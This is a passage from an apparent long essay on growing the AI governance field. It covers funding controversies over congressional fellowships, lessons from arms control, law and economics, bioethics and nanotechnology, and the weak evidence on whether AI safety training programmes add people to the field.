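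Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from biased systems and misinformation. She also thought that licensing advanced AI would protect the few companies able to meet the requirements. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

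Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. He told the Chronicle that Horizon also turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Under Horizon's terms, the host still directs fellows' work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

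These are good replies to the charge that Open Philanthropy controlled what fellows did, but they don't fully address how fellows were selected. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A funder has some influence just by paying for specialists in AI and biosecurity and not in, say, housing. Within AI, though, the fellows worked on a fairly broad range of subjects. Zwetsloot mentioned checking AI tools for fairness, for example.

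Politico did not establish that any fellow had changed a bill. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress lacked staff who understood AI. If Horizon closed, some offices would probably rely more on company lobbyists. Skaggs's proposal seems the best answer, because a senator could keep the fellow and everyone would know who had paid.

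Politico's critics feared that Horizon's fellows would promote the funder's priorities, but some people who share the funder's aims worry that the fellows might not. In the comments on Hazell (2025), *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens asked whether the fellows would use their positions to reduce existential risk at all. A commenter who had recommended donating to Horizon answered that the best measures were where fellows go next and a subjective assessment of how good they are, which he admitted was "not an especially epistemically satisfying answer". Neither Dickens nor Politico's critics had much evidence about what the fellows did at work.

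### Funders on every side

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, probably from late 2025, raised the criticism again, this time over export controls on AI chips, which at least two fellows had worked on. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

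Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum and that hosts decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. An unnamed source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of export controls or effective altruism. Banks may also have already cared about competition with China and wanted a fellow for that reason, in which case the fellow came before the bill but did not cause it. The alleged beneficiaries had also changed since 2023, when critics said the fellows' network would help the leading AI companies. Export controls, by contrast, restrict the sales of Nvidia, the leading chip designer.

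People who favour light regulation face the same charge. Jacobin's *The "Moderate" Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the board of the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI less, includes a donor with a stake in Nvidia. In both cases the funding is a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or were written at a funder's request.

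The timing of a grant doesn't by itself show that the money influenced what the recipient published. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that The Argument, an online magazine, published several articles critical of AI companies after receiving $1 million from Open Philanthropy. But the grant was for journalism on economic growth and related policies, and the editors may already have held those views on AI.

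Funders can change what Congress hears without changing any researcher's mind, because they usually choose people whose views they find promising. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Even if the guidelines work perfectly, the grants pay for more research on the risks that worry Open Philanthropy, and for more researchers who can testify about them. A critic of those priorities would need money for a rival team, even if RAND's staff were honest.

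A fair test of funders' influence would compare institutes that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. If both groups' recommendations continued to differ equally from the funder's, but the winners testified far more often, then the grants brought attention to views the institutes already held. Only the funders have the records to make this comparison.

### Whose idea of safety counts

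Two academic criticisms concern whose knowledge gets authority, rather than who pays for it. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the main technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach that also studies the people and institutions around an AI system. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model may pass every laboratory test and still harm patients if tired doctors stop checking its answers. Governments were then investing heavily in AI safety, and Lazar and Nelson worried that a narrow group was setting the priorities.

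One objection is that a broader definition of safety makes it harder to focus on the worst outcomes. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund accused people of deliberately confusing threats to civilisation with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. The two problems clearly differ in scale, but Solana's example doesn't refute the argument about institutions, because a catastrophe could also begin with people trusting a system they should have checked.

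Researchers have partly addressed the criticism. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). One of the speakers, Rishi Bommasani, became a vice-chair for the EU's code the following year. In January 2025 Lazar published a paper on infrastructure for AI agents with several co-authors, including Anderljung and Rajkumar, who were then helping to draft the code. People who share the critics' concerns have thus gained some standing, but community groups have gained less. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the workshop, noted that these groups were absent from much safety research and said that their proper role remained unclear.

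Cremer and Kemp posed a more basic challenge in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on moral views most people don't share, including hopes for a technologically transformed future. If a small group with unusual values defines the danger, its members may also favour remedies that others would reject, such as intrusive surveillance to stop a single terrorist.

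A defender could reply that the truth about a risk doesn't depend on how many people share the expert's values. Engineers can warn that a dam may fail without resembling the people who live below it. But their expertise doesn't settle whether those people should move or pay for repairs. Similarly, experts can estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a weapon, but elected representatives should decide how much liberty to give up to prevent that. The EU combined the two roles to some extent. Thirteen experts wrote the text, about 1,000 participants could comment, and public authorities judged the result. Civil society organisations could take part only if they showed that they were present in the EU and represented the people affected.

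### Who decides which views are thoughtful

"Thoughtful" in Dafoe's phrase could describe how someone reasons or what they conclude. A researcher might study the evidence for two years and decide that long-term risks from AI are small. Even if her reasoning is excellent, she would have trouble getting a fellowship from an organisation founded to reduce those risks. Dafoe also describes the field as people who "care about" long-term AI governance, and the researcher might reasonably decide to care about something else.

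Many people decide whose views deserve attention, including grantmakers, programme staff, journal reviewers, journalists and the officials who write invitations, and they notice each other's decisions. For example, a grant helps someone to publish, and the publication reassures an official who has never spoken to the grantmaker. Endorsements that look independent may therefore all depend on one person's first impression.

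Checking advisers' predictions would give the field some independent evidence of their reliability. In one GovAI study of epidemic risk, AI systems had already reached capabilities that experts had not expected until after 2030. Those experts may know a great deal about biology and still be poor at predicting how fast AI will progress. Others could discover the mistake because the experts had written down a date.

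The Brier score is a common way to grade predictions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Suppose two advisers predict events that each have an 80 per cent chance of happening. The careful one says 80 per cent every time, and the overconfident one says 95 per cent.

| | Careful adviser | Overconfident adviser |
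|---|---|---|
| Score when the event happens | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Score when it does not | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| Average over many events | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The careful adviser is better on average but looks worse on four questions out of five. A statistical test would need about 220 independent predictions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few advisers make that many testable predictions about AI policy, and the outcomes are often related, as when one election determines whether several bills pass. A minister who remembers only the last few predictions may well promote the worse adviser.

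The field could get a clearer answer if programmes asked all their finalists to forecast the same 20 events, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill or a model will reach a given test score. A few years later, the programmes could compare the accuracy of the people they admitted with that of the people they rejected. Good forecasters can still make poor advisers, and forecasting accuracy is a weak measure of a person's values. But if the rejected finalists did equally well, the programmes would have reason to doubt that they were selecting for good judgement about AI.

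## What earlier fields show

Nobody will know for years whether today's AI governance researchers are giving good advice, but some older fields have had time to succeed or fail. American strategists helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons, and a law professor taught economics to almost half of American federal judges. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology became famous but never convinced chemists.

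### The strategists behind nuclear arms control

After the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, governments kept proposing that all countries give up nuclear weapons, but none did. By about 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists had the more modest idea that two enemies could keep their weapons but agree on limits that made war less likely.

Nuclear strategists reached the odd conclusion that a country could make war more likely by defending its own cities. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 900 of the other's. The victim can still fire back with 100, which is enough to deter an attack. Now suppose each country builds a defence that stops 95 per cent of the missiles aimed at its cities. Only five of the victim's 100 missiles would get through, compared with 50 if it had fired all 1,000 at cities before being attacked. The defence is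 most useful to whoever strikes first, so in a crisis each side has more reason to fear an attack. Both might be safer if they agreed to limit their defences.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argues that an American epistemic community of the kind Haas defined played a key part in making arms control an international practice. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models instead of experience.

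Much of the early research on arms control came from universities and from the RAND Corporation, which the US Air Force funded. Many of the field's first members were already established physicists or economists, such as Thomas Schelling, and they learned from one another at seminars and at a summer study in Massachusetts in 1960. When John F. Kennedy became president the next year, he brought several people from these circles into government, including Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that same year.

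American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, where they could discuss such ideas informally. The Soviet government was slower to accept them. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument against missile defences, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. The idea took about 12 years to get from the seminars to the treaty.

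The treaty might have come about without the strategists. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both governments had reason to save money. Structural realists, who explain international politics mainly by the balance of power between states, can account for a deal on those grounds. Adler replies, in a passage quoted in the reading notes *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), that his approach can explain why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control in the first place. Even if the balance of power explains why they wanted a deal, the strategists' theory explains why it limited defences.

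Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions, which agreed on some points against their rivals. This is encouraging for long-term AI governance, whose members disagree about the main threat. They may need to agree only on a few measures, such as reporting serious accidents.

### How Henry Manne taught lawyers economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. Suppose a railway could prevent a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $200,000 accident by spending $1,000 a year on a barrier. The expected loss is $2,000 a year (0.01 × 200,000), so on this approach the railway is negligent if it doesn't build the barrier. If the barrier cost $3,000 a year, the railway would not be negligent.

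The standard history of the field is Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser summarises it for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), and thought it perhaps the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he had read or skimmed. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Friedrich Hayek arranged the Volker Fund money that brought Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to the university.

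Early researchers made discoveries easily. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure by pointing out that in bankruptcy, too, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

Building a profession took longer. In 1971 Henry Manne, a law professor, started a summer school in economics for other law professors. In 1974 he founded a Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, which Gindis and Medema (2022) call the model for similar centres at leading law schools. He also raised money for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 people on this programme, 16 became academics, mostly in law schools. An American law degree normally takes three years, so these fellows had far more training than Nadia would get in a three-month fellowship.

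Manne's main successor as a builder of the field was the John M. Olin Foundation, set up by a manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition. It learned about the subject from Manne and from the early 1980s paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other universities wanted them, and eight more got them between 1986 and 1989. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, a sympathetic account, puts the foundation's spending on the field at more than $68 million from 1977 to 2002. Manne instead built George Mason University's whole law school around the subject while he was its dean, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes.

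The foundation had political aims. Its director, James Piereson, admitted that he saw economics as "a way into the law schools" and expected it to make people more conservative, according to a newspaper report quoted by Leiter Reports (2005). But the foundation couldn't control what the field became. According to another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics as it grew more respectable, and it became so mathematical that many lawyers lost interest. The post adds that Olin fellowships helped students impress employers but probably changed few careers.

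Teles draws a lesson from Manne's courses that supports Dafoe's advice to concentrate on good research. The courses created networks that later helped conservatives find government staff and judicial candidates. The courses could do this because Manne did not aim at it directly. Professors and judges came because they found the teaching stimulating.

Conservatives had less success elsewhere. Their first public-interest law firms, organised by region, depended on local businesses that abandoned free-market principles whenever they could benefit from a subsidy. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report on these failures for one of the funders, the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations moved their money as a result, and a second generation of firms won important cases at the Supreme Court. AI governance funders could commission a similar review, preferably from someone who doesn't depend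 on them for grants.

Manne was also lucky. *Gindis and Medema on Henry Manne* (2026) argues that his success depended on law schools already wanting more social science and on a rival movement based on sociology failing to establish itself. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a review of Teles's book, connects the movement's rise to the decline of the political order Franklin Roosevelt created and to Ronald Reagan's presidency. In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) takes Teles's most important finding to be that legal change needs trained advocates and judges as well as popular demand. If so, Reagan's victory created openings that Manne's students were ready to fill.

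### What two weeks of economics did to judges' rulings

From 1976, Manne also ran a two-week course for federal judges at a beachside hotel, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. Economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson taught the judges about markets, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied how the judges' decisions changed. They linked attendance records to about 200,000 published appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. The organisers invited every judge and accepted applications in the order they arrived. For about ten years more judges applied than there were places, so the year in which an applicant attended depended partly on chance.

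Ash and colleagues compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among judges on the same court who attended in other years. In an invented example, Judge Adams attends in 1980 and Judge Baker in 1984. Between 1979 and 1981, the share of cases in which Adams votes against regulators rises from 40 to 58 per cent, while Baker's rises from 40 to 42. The estimated effect is 16 percentage points (18 − 2). Courts assign cases more or less at random, so differences in the judges' cases are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions had already been following a different trend.

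| What changed after the course | Estimated change | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.5 before 1987 | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been changing their votes |
| Chance that a convicted defendant goes to prison | Up by about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend could explain part of it |
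| Length of sentence | Up by about 20 per cent | The result depends more on the statistical method |

The votes against agencies are the most important result, but in most versions of the analysis the judges' voting was already changing in the three years before they took the course. This earlier trend is no longer statistically significant after small changes to the method, while the effect of the course remains. However, that effect disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year. The course probably changed votes, though perhaps by less than 16 points.

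The findings contradict a confident claim by Leiter Reports in 2005 that, outside antitrust, economic analysis had had a negligible effect beyond the universities. Antitrust is also where one would most expect the course to matter. Manne stressed the subject when he asked eleven large companies for money, and ten soon sent him $10,000 each. The abstract of an earlier version of the study by Ash and colleagues reported more lenient antitrust rulings. The abstract of the version published in 2026 omits this, and the 2024 draft found mostly noisy results from only about 100 cases.

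Ash and colleagues also estimated the course's effect on the courts as a whole. They multiplied their lowest short-run or long-run estimate of its effect on conservative voting in economic cases, 5 percentage points, by the 40 per cent of judges who attended. The result is 2 points, a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. The 5-point estimate is imprecise, so the true share could be much larger or close to nothing.

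The judges changed their rulings without joining a research field, which looks like another success for the product model, but they also gained contacts. Ash and colleagues think economics persuaded the judges because it is rigorous and the teachers had academic reputations to protect. Manne's centre also kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events, and attendees appointed by Republican presidents became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Researchers who worked on the study wrote in LPE Project's *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (2018) that the course brought judges into a conservative intellectual network. The study can't separate the effect of the lectures from that of the contacts.

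Even if the lectures caused the entire effect, they depended on the decades the field had spent producing the ideas and the people who could teach them. Manne could not have offered this course in 1946. Federal judges are also unusually free to act on a new idea, because they have life tenure and wide discretion. A minister who had taken the same course would still have to persuade her party and the finance ministry.

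### Why molecular nanotechnology stalled

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building tiny machines, called assemblers, that could put materials together atom by atom. Assemblers could in principle make almost anything the laws of nature allow. Philanthropists and a small group of enthusiasts continued to support the idea, but it attracted little research money. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

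Muehlhauser suspects that the enthusiasts erred by writing for the public before they had done much technical work and by dismissing the chemists whose help they needed. Chemists resented an unproven idea getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly believed it was also getting a lot of money. They responded by treating Drexler's field as outside real science, which made it even harder to recruit chemists.

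Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, had the same trouble, but worse. One cryonicist, who may be biased, says that scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their professional societies' rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser counts only about 250 people frozen since the 1960s.

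Both efforts may have failed simply because assemblers are impossible to build and frozen people impossible to revive, in which case being more polite would have helped the advocates little. Muehlhauser accepts this and is very uncertain whether the hostility made any difference. His warning about neighbouring fields is still worth heeding, because following it takes little effort. AI governance researchers need computer scientists, lawyers and AI ethics researchers, and a funder who pays for a popular campaign about catastrophe before solid research supports it may alienate all three.

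### How bioethicists took over a subject that doctors neglected

Bioethics shows what can happen when neighbouring fields aren't interested in new questions. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but their main professional body, the American Medical Association, left each doctor to interpret its principles. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that philosophers and theologians wanted to spend time on, but most doctors didn't.

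The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors paid for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute founded in 1969, which held workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published a journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. People hired there in the early years wrote the field's leading textbook and the Belmont Report, a set of principles for research on human beings. When government commissions and courts wanted experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available to advise them.

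Bioethicists also gained influence in medical schools. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and many teachers used the bioethicists' textbook because doctors hadn't written one. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million of funding over about a decade probably played a major role in these changes.

Europe provides a rough comparison. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European countries had the same new technologies, but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch society negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no important part. This suggests that the money helped American bioethicists so much because no one else had claimed their subject. In AI governance, by contrast, companies, computer scientists,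 lawyers and ethicists all claim authority over at least part of it.

### Four conditions for acceptance

Sociologists have tried to work out what successful new fields have in common. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, studied organised efforts to advance new ideas against resistance from other scholars. In their theory, such a movement is more likely to emerge and win acceptance when high-status people are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas; when it has access to jobs, prestige and organisations; when it has places where members can spend time with possible recruits; and when it presents its ideas in terms that appeal to people in the fields it wants to change. The table gives a judgement of how well each case fits these four conditions.

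| Condition | Arms control | Law and economics | Bioethics | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied people of high status | Yes, eminent physicists and strategists | Yes, though more in economics than in law | Weak, since most founders were outsiders to medicine | Few, at least in chemistry |
| Jobs, prestige and organisations | Strong, with the Air Force, universities and then the White House | Strong, after Olin chose elite law schools | Good, with two well-funded institutes | Weak |
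| Places to meet recruits | Seminars and summer studies | Manne's courses and the university centres | Visiting posts and graduate training | Few inside chemistry departments |
| Ideas that appeal to the target field | Stability without giving up weapons | A principled way to decide close cases | Usable principles for hospitals and courts | Poor, as advocates dismissed chemists' work |

The theory fits three of the cases well. Bioethics is the exception. Baker describes its founders as an "oddball collection" of people with little standing in medicine, yet they succeeded, presumably because so few doctors were competing with them.

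The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because knowing how a field turned out can affect how we judge the conditions. Success made many founders famous, so it is easy to describe them as high-status from the start. It is also easy to assume that a failed field presented its ideas badly. A fairer test would have several people independently rate 30 young fields on the four conditions today, and compare the ratings with how the fields have fared 15 years later.

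Judged by these conditions, long-term AI governance is doing reasonably well. It has an eminent dissatisfied insider in Yoshua Bengio, philanthropic money, some posts in government, and fellowships that bring newcomers together with experts. It is weakest in how it presents its ideas, if Ahmed and colleagues and other critics are right that its founding assumptions appeal mainly to people who already share them.

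### What the success stories leave out

People mostly write histories of fields that succeeded, and this can make ordinary activities look like causes of success. Suppose 80 of 100 new fields run seminars and fellowships and 20 don't, and a tenth of each group succeeds. A historian who studied only the ten successful fields would find seminars and fellowships in eight of them, even though these activities made no difference to success. Muehlhauser included failures, but he chose his cases partly because good sources existed, and he spent less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement.

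Teles's advice on how to give money has the same problem. He found that conservative funders accepted vague, distant goals and relied more on their own judgement of people than on measurements. This worked for Olin and Manne, but few historians write about the other funders who have surely trusted the wrong people for 20 years and achieved nothing.

Some fields have also grown without a small group of funders directing them. Foundations provided early money for many American environmental organisations, but public concern also grew quickly. The share of Americans who put air and water pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 per cent in 1965 to 53 per cent in 1970. The main environmental groups contributed almost nothing to one of the movement's most useful laws, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects. The law's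 vague wording on those assessments was nearly left out of the final bill, and the courts then happened to interpret it broadly.

These cases are also a poor guide to what a funder can achieve quickly. Law and economics took some 30 to 40 years to spread from a few scholars in Chicago to the legal mainstream, and bioethicists took about 15 years to get their subject into most medical schools. That is too slow if governments make the most important decisions about AI in the next five years. The quickest successes came from recruiting established scholars, as arms control did, and from teaching people who already had power, as Manne did with the judges. For AI governance, that would mean giving experienced lawyers, engineers and diplomats a few months to learn the subject, and running short courses for officials. Training new doctoral students makes more sense if change comes more slowly.

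None of these histories shows that the winners were right. Judges who took Manne's course sent more people to prison, although the course did not focus on criminal law. Economists at the time argued that severe punishments could make up for a low chance of being caught. Ash and colleagues cite later research suggesting that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does. If so, some defendants went to prison because of a theory that economists have since revised. Such influence can be hard to undo, particularly in a legal system built on precedent. Between 1976 and 2005, appeal rulings cited opinions by Manne's former students more than 300,000 times.

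## Do the programmes add people who would not have come anyway?

Chance partly decided when each judge took Manne's course, so researchers could estimate its effect. No AI governance fellowship has published comparable data. Most training programmes report a placement rate, the share of former participants who now work in the field. A programme can have a high placement rate because it trains people well or because it admits people who would have succeeded anyway.

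### From 80 placements to ten extra people

Suppose a programme funds 100 fellows, and 80 of them work in the field 18 months later. It turned away another 100 applicants who were about as good, and 60 of them also work in the field at that point. The programme's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is then about 20 people.

The answer depends on choosing the right comparison group. If the programme had followed 100 people picked at random from everyone it rejected, perhaps only 30 would be working in the field, and it might have claimed credit for 50. Thirty of those 50 would reflect a selection effect, a difference due to whom the programme admitted rather than what it taught them.

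Some of the 20 also took jobs that somebody else would have done equally well, which is called displacement. If this happened in half the cases, the field gained ten people.

| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who later work in the field | 80 | $62,500 |
| Fellows who would not have entered without the programme | 20 | $250,000 |
| Net additions, after displacement | 10 | $500,000 |

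Half a million dollars may still be a fair price for someone who works on AI governance for ten years. But relying on placement rates can lead a funder to choose the wrong programme. Suppose a second programme also spends $5 million on 100 fellows, but recruits experienced customs lawyers who had never thought about AI. Only 50 of them enter the field, compared with ten of its near-misses, so 40 came because of the programme. It costs more per placement than the first programme ($100,000 against $62,500) but half as much per person it brought into the field ($125,000 against $250,000).

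Displacement is usually partial. When a fellow gets a job, the runner-up may find another one in the field, in which case the field has still grown. If the fellow is better than the runner-up, the employer gets a better employee. But a ministry with five posts for AI advisers will have five advisers whoever trains them, so a fellowship can improve their quality but not increase their number. Fellows who start new organisations create posts, so they displace fewer people.

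### What 17 programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes. She used AI to search for their claims about results and checked each figure against the live page. None of the 17 had published any comparison group, whether rejected applicants, matched outsiders or a randomised control group. None had announced its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats next to their headline figure, and one published a full cost per outcome.

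Most of the 17 programmes train people for technical work, but some, including ERA, Talos and Horizon, prepare people for governance or policy. GovAI was not among the 17. Talos had published its 70 per cent success rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses, claimed that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or give the number of graduates.

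These programmes are mostly small, and few of their staff have any training in evaluation. But they score applicants, keep their contact details and reject most of them, so they already have much of what they would need to compare the people they accepted with those they rejected.

The audit prompted at least one programme, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment it had written for a funding application. ML4Good runs free bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, including some on governance and strategy. It says the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for the people who didn't respond, the full cost per outcome and some caveats, and that it chose the outcomes before surveying alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

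### What alumni say about themselves

The best-documented survey comes from technical AI safety. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) responded. Of those who responded, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment (49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent independently).

The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they worked on alignment. The true placement rate was 36 per cent if none of the 85 who didn't reply did such work, and 90 per cent if all of them did. The true rate is probably nearer the middle, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys.

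MATS also asked what difference the programme had made, and 78 per cent of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. The report combines these two answers, although they express very different levels of confidence. Even a careful respondent has to guess what would have happened without the programme. A fellow who goes on to join a ministry, for example, may know that her supervisor recommended her, but not whether she would have got a similar job anyway after a few more applications.

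Other answers suggest that many of the alumni were already committed. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might otherwise have done that winter, 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent mentioned it with a mentor. They could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent might have done alignment research anyway. They might not have stayed in the field, though, because someone can work alone for a winter, run out of savings and return to a software company.

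A larger survey in 2025 reached 123 alumni. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect, since successful alumni are more likely to respond. Thirty-two respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The commentary plays down skills, although they were the most common single answer. Résumés, connections and references were mentioned more often than skills only when counted together.

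A better résumé or reference helps one candidate displace another for a job, so the field may gain nobody. Improved skill can be a gain even if someone else would have filled the job, because the work gets done better.

Programmes can improve on self-reports by checking what people planned before they applied. One provider of introductory courses looked up 342 alumni and found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when they started. It then reread the applications of the 105 newcomers and found that 85 had already wanted to work in the field, while 20 had expressed no such interest. The provider believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. They make up at most 6 per cent of the alumni, whereas a placement rate would count everyone now in the field, or 36 per cent. Some of the 85 may also have needed the course, since many people who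 want to enter a field never do.

### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps and surveyed participants from all of them. Depending on the method, the share of people whom the camp turned into researchers varies more than tenfold:

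| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI after the camp but never before it | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier experience of related research | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't respond | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb Research preferred the second figure and settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. With a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and about 100 participants, that comes to between $6,000 and $60,000 for each new researcher. Most of the spread comes from the uncertain budget. For comparison, a year's grant for someone to learn AI safety skills cost about $53,000.

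The 7.9 per cent figure is still a judgement about eight careers, with no rejected applicants for comparison. The assessment acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might have become researchers without it. One publication is also a low standard for calling someone a researcher. The costs would double if half the new researchers displaced someone else.

Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Leech appears in the assessment as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. The assessment still includes the unflattering 1.6 per cent figure, and it is more informative than anything most of the better-funded programmes have released.

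### A model that counts years of research

Some evaluators try to estimate how much research a programme causes. A published model of four student programmes in technical AI safety measures this in "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems robust against deliberate attacks. A year of a professor's work counts as ten units, and a year of an engineer's or doctoral student's work counts as a tenth of a unit. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

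In the model's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Anyone who becomes one works for 58 years, and works on a relevant topic only because of the programme. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 years of relevant research, or 58 years for every million dollars. The full version also adjusts for ability, relevance, career stage and the chance of leaving AI, and discounts future work by 20 per cent a year.

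| Programme | Cost | Research years before the last adjustments | Research years after them | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 900 | 17 | 340 |

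The last adjustments, for career stage, people leaving AI, and time, cut the benefit of the Atlas Fellowship by a factor of about 70 and that of the student group by about 20. A high-school student's best research is many years away, and at the model's discount rate, a year of work ten years from now counts for less than a fifth as much as a year of work today. Someone who expects the important research to happen in the 2040s would get very different results from the same model.

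The modellers described their assumptions as first guesses, mostly made quickly, and had not discussed those about the Atlas Fellowship with the fellowship's key organisers. One guess is how relevant each student's research would have been without the programme, so the model assumes who would have come anyway. Its formula also has no term for displacement.

A governance version would need even more guesses, such as how many research papers one good adviser to a minister is worth. Such a model is useful for finding which assumptions matter most, and a funder could then pay someone to measure them.

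### How the programmes reply

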